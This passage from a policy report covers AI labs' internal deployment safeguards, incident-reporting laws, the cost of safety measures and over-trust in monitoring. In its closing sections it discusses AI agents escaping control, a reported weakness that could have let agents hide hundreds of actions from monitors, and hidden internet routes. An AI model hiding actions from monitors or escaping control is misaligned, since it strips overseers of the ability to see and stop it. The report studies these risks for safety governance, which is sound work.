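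*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. A new system called Control Room gives each job a number and checks whether the job still has permission to run. If a person or monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests, much as Gruetzemacher's circuit-breakers disconnect by default.

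*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI changes its safeguards as a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. A model must pass a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it does not yet know how well the model will behave. Once staff use the model for everyday work, it may have access to the internet, internal messages and company code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring. The company says its new requirements slow releases, and it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards.

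In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate with safety roadmaps and risk reports. Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

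In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could be especially useful in a fast takeoff, because they could see an acceleration months before it showed in public products.

### What the law requires

According to Kwon and Casper, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose nearly identical duties on large developers for the AI they use internally. Developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter.

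California's law allows 15 days to report an incident and New York's allows 72 hours, although both require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California protects some employees who report concerns, while New York does not but requires developers to register with the state. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main gap is that neither law defines "extensive" use. A model might begin as an experiment and gradually take over much of a company's research without a clear point when the duty to review it begins. Regulators also receive summaries without the underlying test results, and they have no independent way to check those summaries.

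Kwon and Casper warn that quarterly reports may become outdated as the systems they describe change. The faster the takeoff, the more serious this problem is. Between two quarterly reports, capability grows by a factor of 1.7 if it doubles every 120 days, eight if it doubles every 30 days, and about 500 if it doubles every ten days. With a ten-day doubling time, capability grows by a factor of 2.8 before a 15-day incident deadline, but only 1.2 before a 72-hour deadline. Even a short deadline doesn't help with incidents the developer hasn't noticed.

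It would be better to require a report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable model. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues recommend this in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* and propose a standard report that would satisfy the two state laws and the European Union's Code of Practice. They point out that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A period that long could fall entirely between two quarterly reports.

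The European rules are less clear. Companies that sign the Code of Practice commit to assessing and reducing serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but they owe regulators a detailed report only when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly see a general description of the company's safety processes. Companies also decide for themselves whether a change is large enough to require a new assessment, so many small improvements could add up to a much more capable system without triggering one.

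Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the AI Act, the law behind the code, applies to internal use. Apollo argues that it does, because the Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU. The main exception is for systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Apollo reads this exception narrowly, so the Act would still cover an AI system that helps develop commercial models. No court has settled the point, and a company could argue that its AI research qualifies as scientific research.

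A proposed US federal law would let officials request code, training data and model weights. But its ban on deploying AI that breaks the rules applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, and officials can't request documents from a company they don't know is covered. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

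Legal compliance is only part of a company's safety work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal duties, while its separate Preparedness Framework sets out its own approach to severe risks, which OpenAI says can go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI can change the Preparedness Framework without a legislature's approval, so it can adapt quickly in a fast takeoff but can also abandon the commitment more easily.

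### Cost and competition

Safeguards use computing power and delay products. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives a figure of 20 per cent more computing overhead during development and argues that this will reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to enter the market.

In Gan's model, the effect on development speed would be modest. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a developer that gets a sixth less out of its computers does research about 9 per cent more slowly. Because its computing power keeps growing, an 18-month takeoff would lengthen to only about 19 months. That is a small delay to accept if the monitoring lowers p by anything close to half. The objection is stronger for smaller companies, which may be unable to afford the security programme of a large developer.

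Competition is a harder problem, because a developer that pauses falls further behind when growth is fast. During an 11-day pause, a rival's capability grows by a factor of 1.07 if it doubles every 120 days, but by 2.1 if it doubles every ten days. Developers would therefore be most reluctant to pause when pausing might matter most, a problem Anthropic describes explicitly in its new scaling policy. A company may also reason that if it stops, a less careful competitor will build the dangerous system instead.

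Common rules would reduce this pressure if they also applied to foreign rivals, or if they delayed domestic developers by less than their lead over those rivals. Some safeguards also help a company compete. Clymer and colleagues recommend strong weight security partly because a thief could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without recruiting a team of human researchers. A developer that invests in such protections early may need fewer pauses later, when each pause would set it back further.

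### False confidence

A safeguard can increase risk if people trust it too much. Suppose a developer believes its new monitoring has halved p and therefore runs twice as many agents, expecting p to stay at 2 per cent. If the monitoring has cut each agent's chance of escape by only a tenth, p rises to 3.6 per cent. The mistake adds 0.016 percentage points of risk in the slow takeoff and 0.64 in the fast one.

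OpenAI's internal systems give grounds for this worry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in them during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's own tests found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

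The 35-second limit could also mislead people. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the time starts only after the decision to stop a job, and that OpenAI has published neither independent test results nor the number of false alarms. Control Room could have removed nearly all of the three days OpenAI spent shutting down its models in July, but the response would still have taken 12 days.

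The monitor detected the September incident, which is some reason to think that detection has improved too, but one success doesn't show how often the monitor fails. Outsiders could estimate its miss rate by secretly staging misbehaviour during ordinary work and counting how much of it the monitor reports. If it catches 95 of 100 attempts, a developer has some basis for giving agents more access. The developer would have to repeat the test with each more capable model, and would have a month to do so if capability doubled every 30 days.
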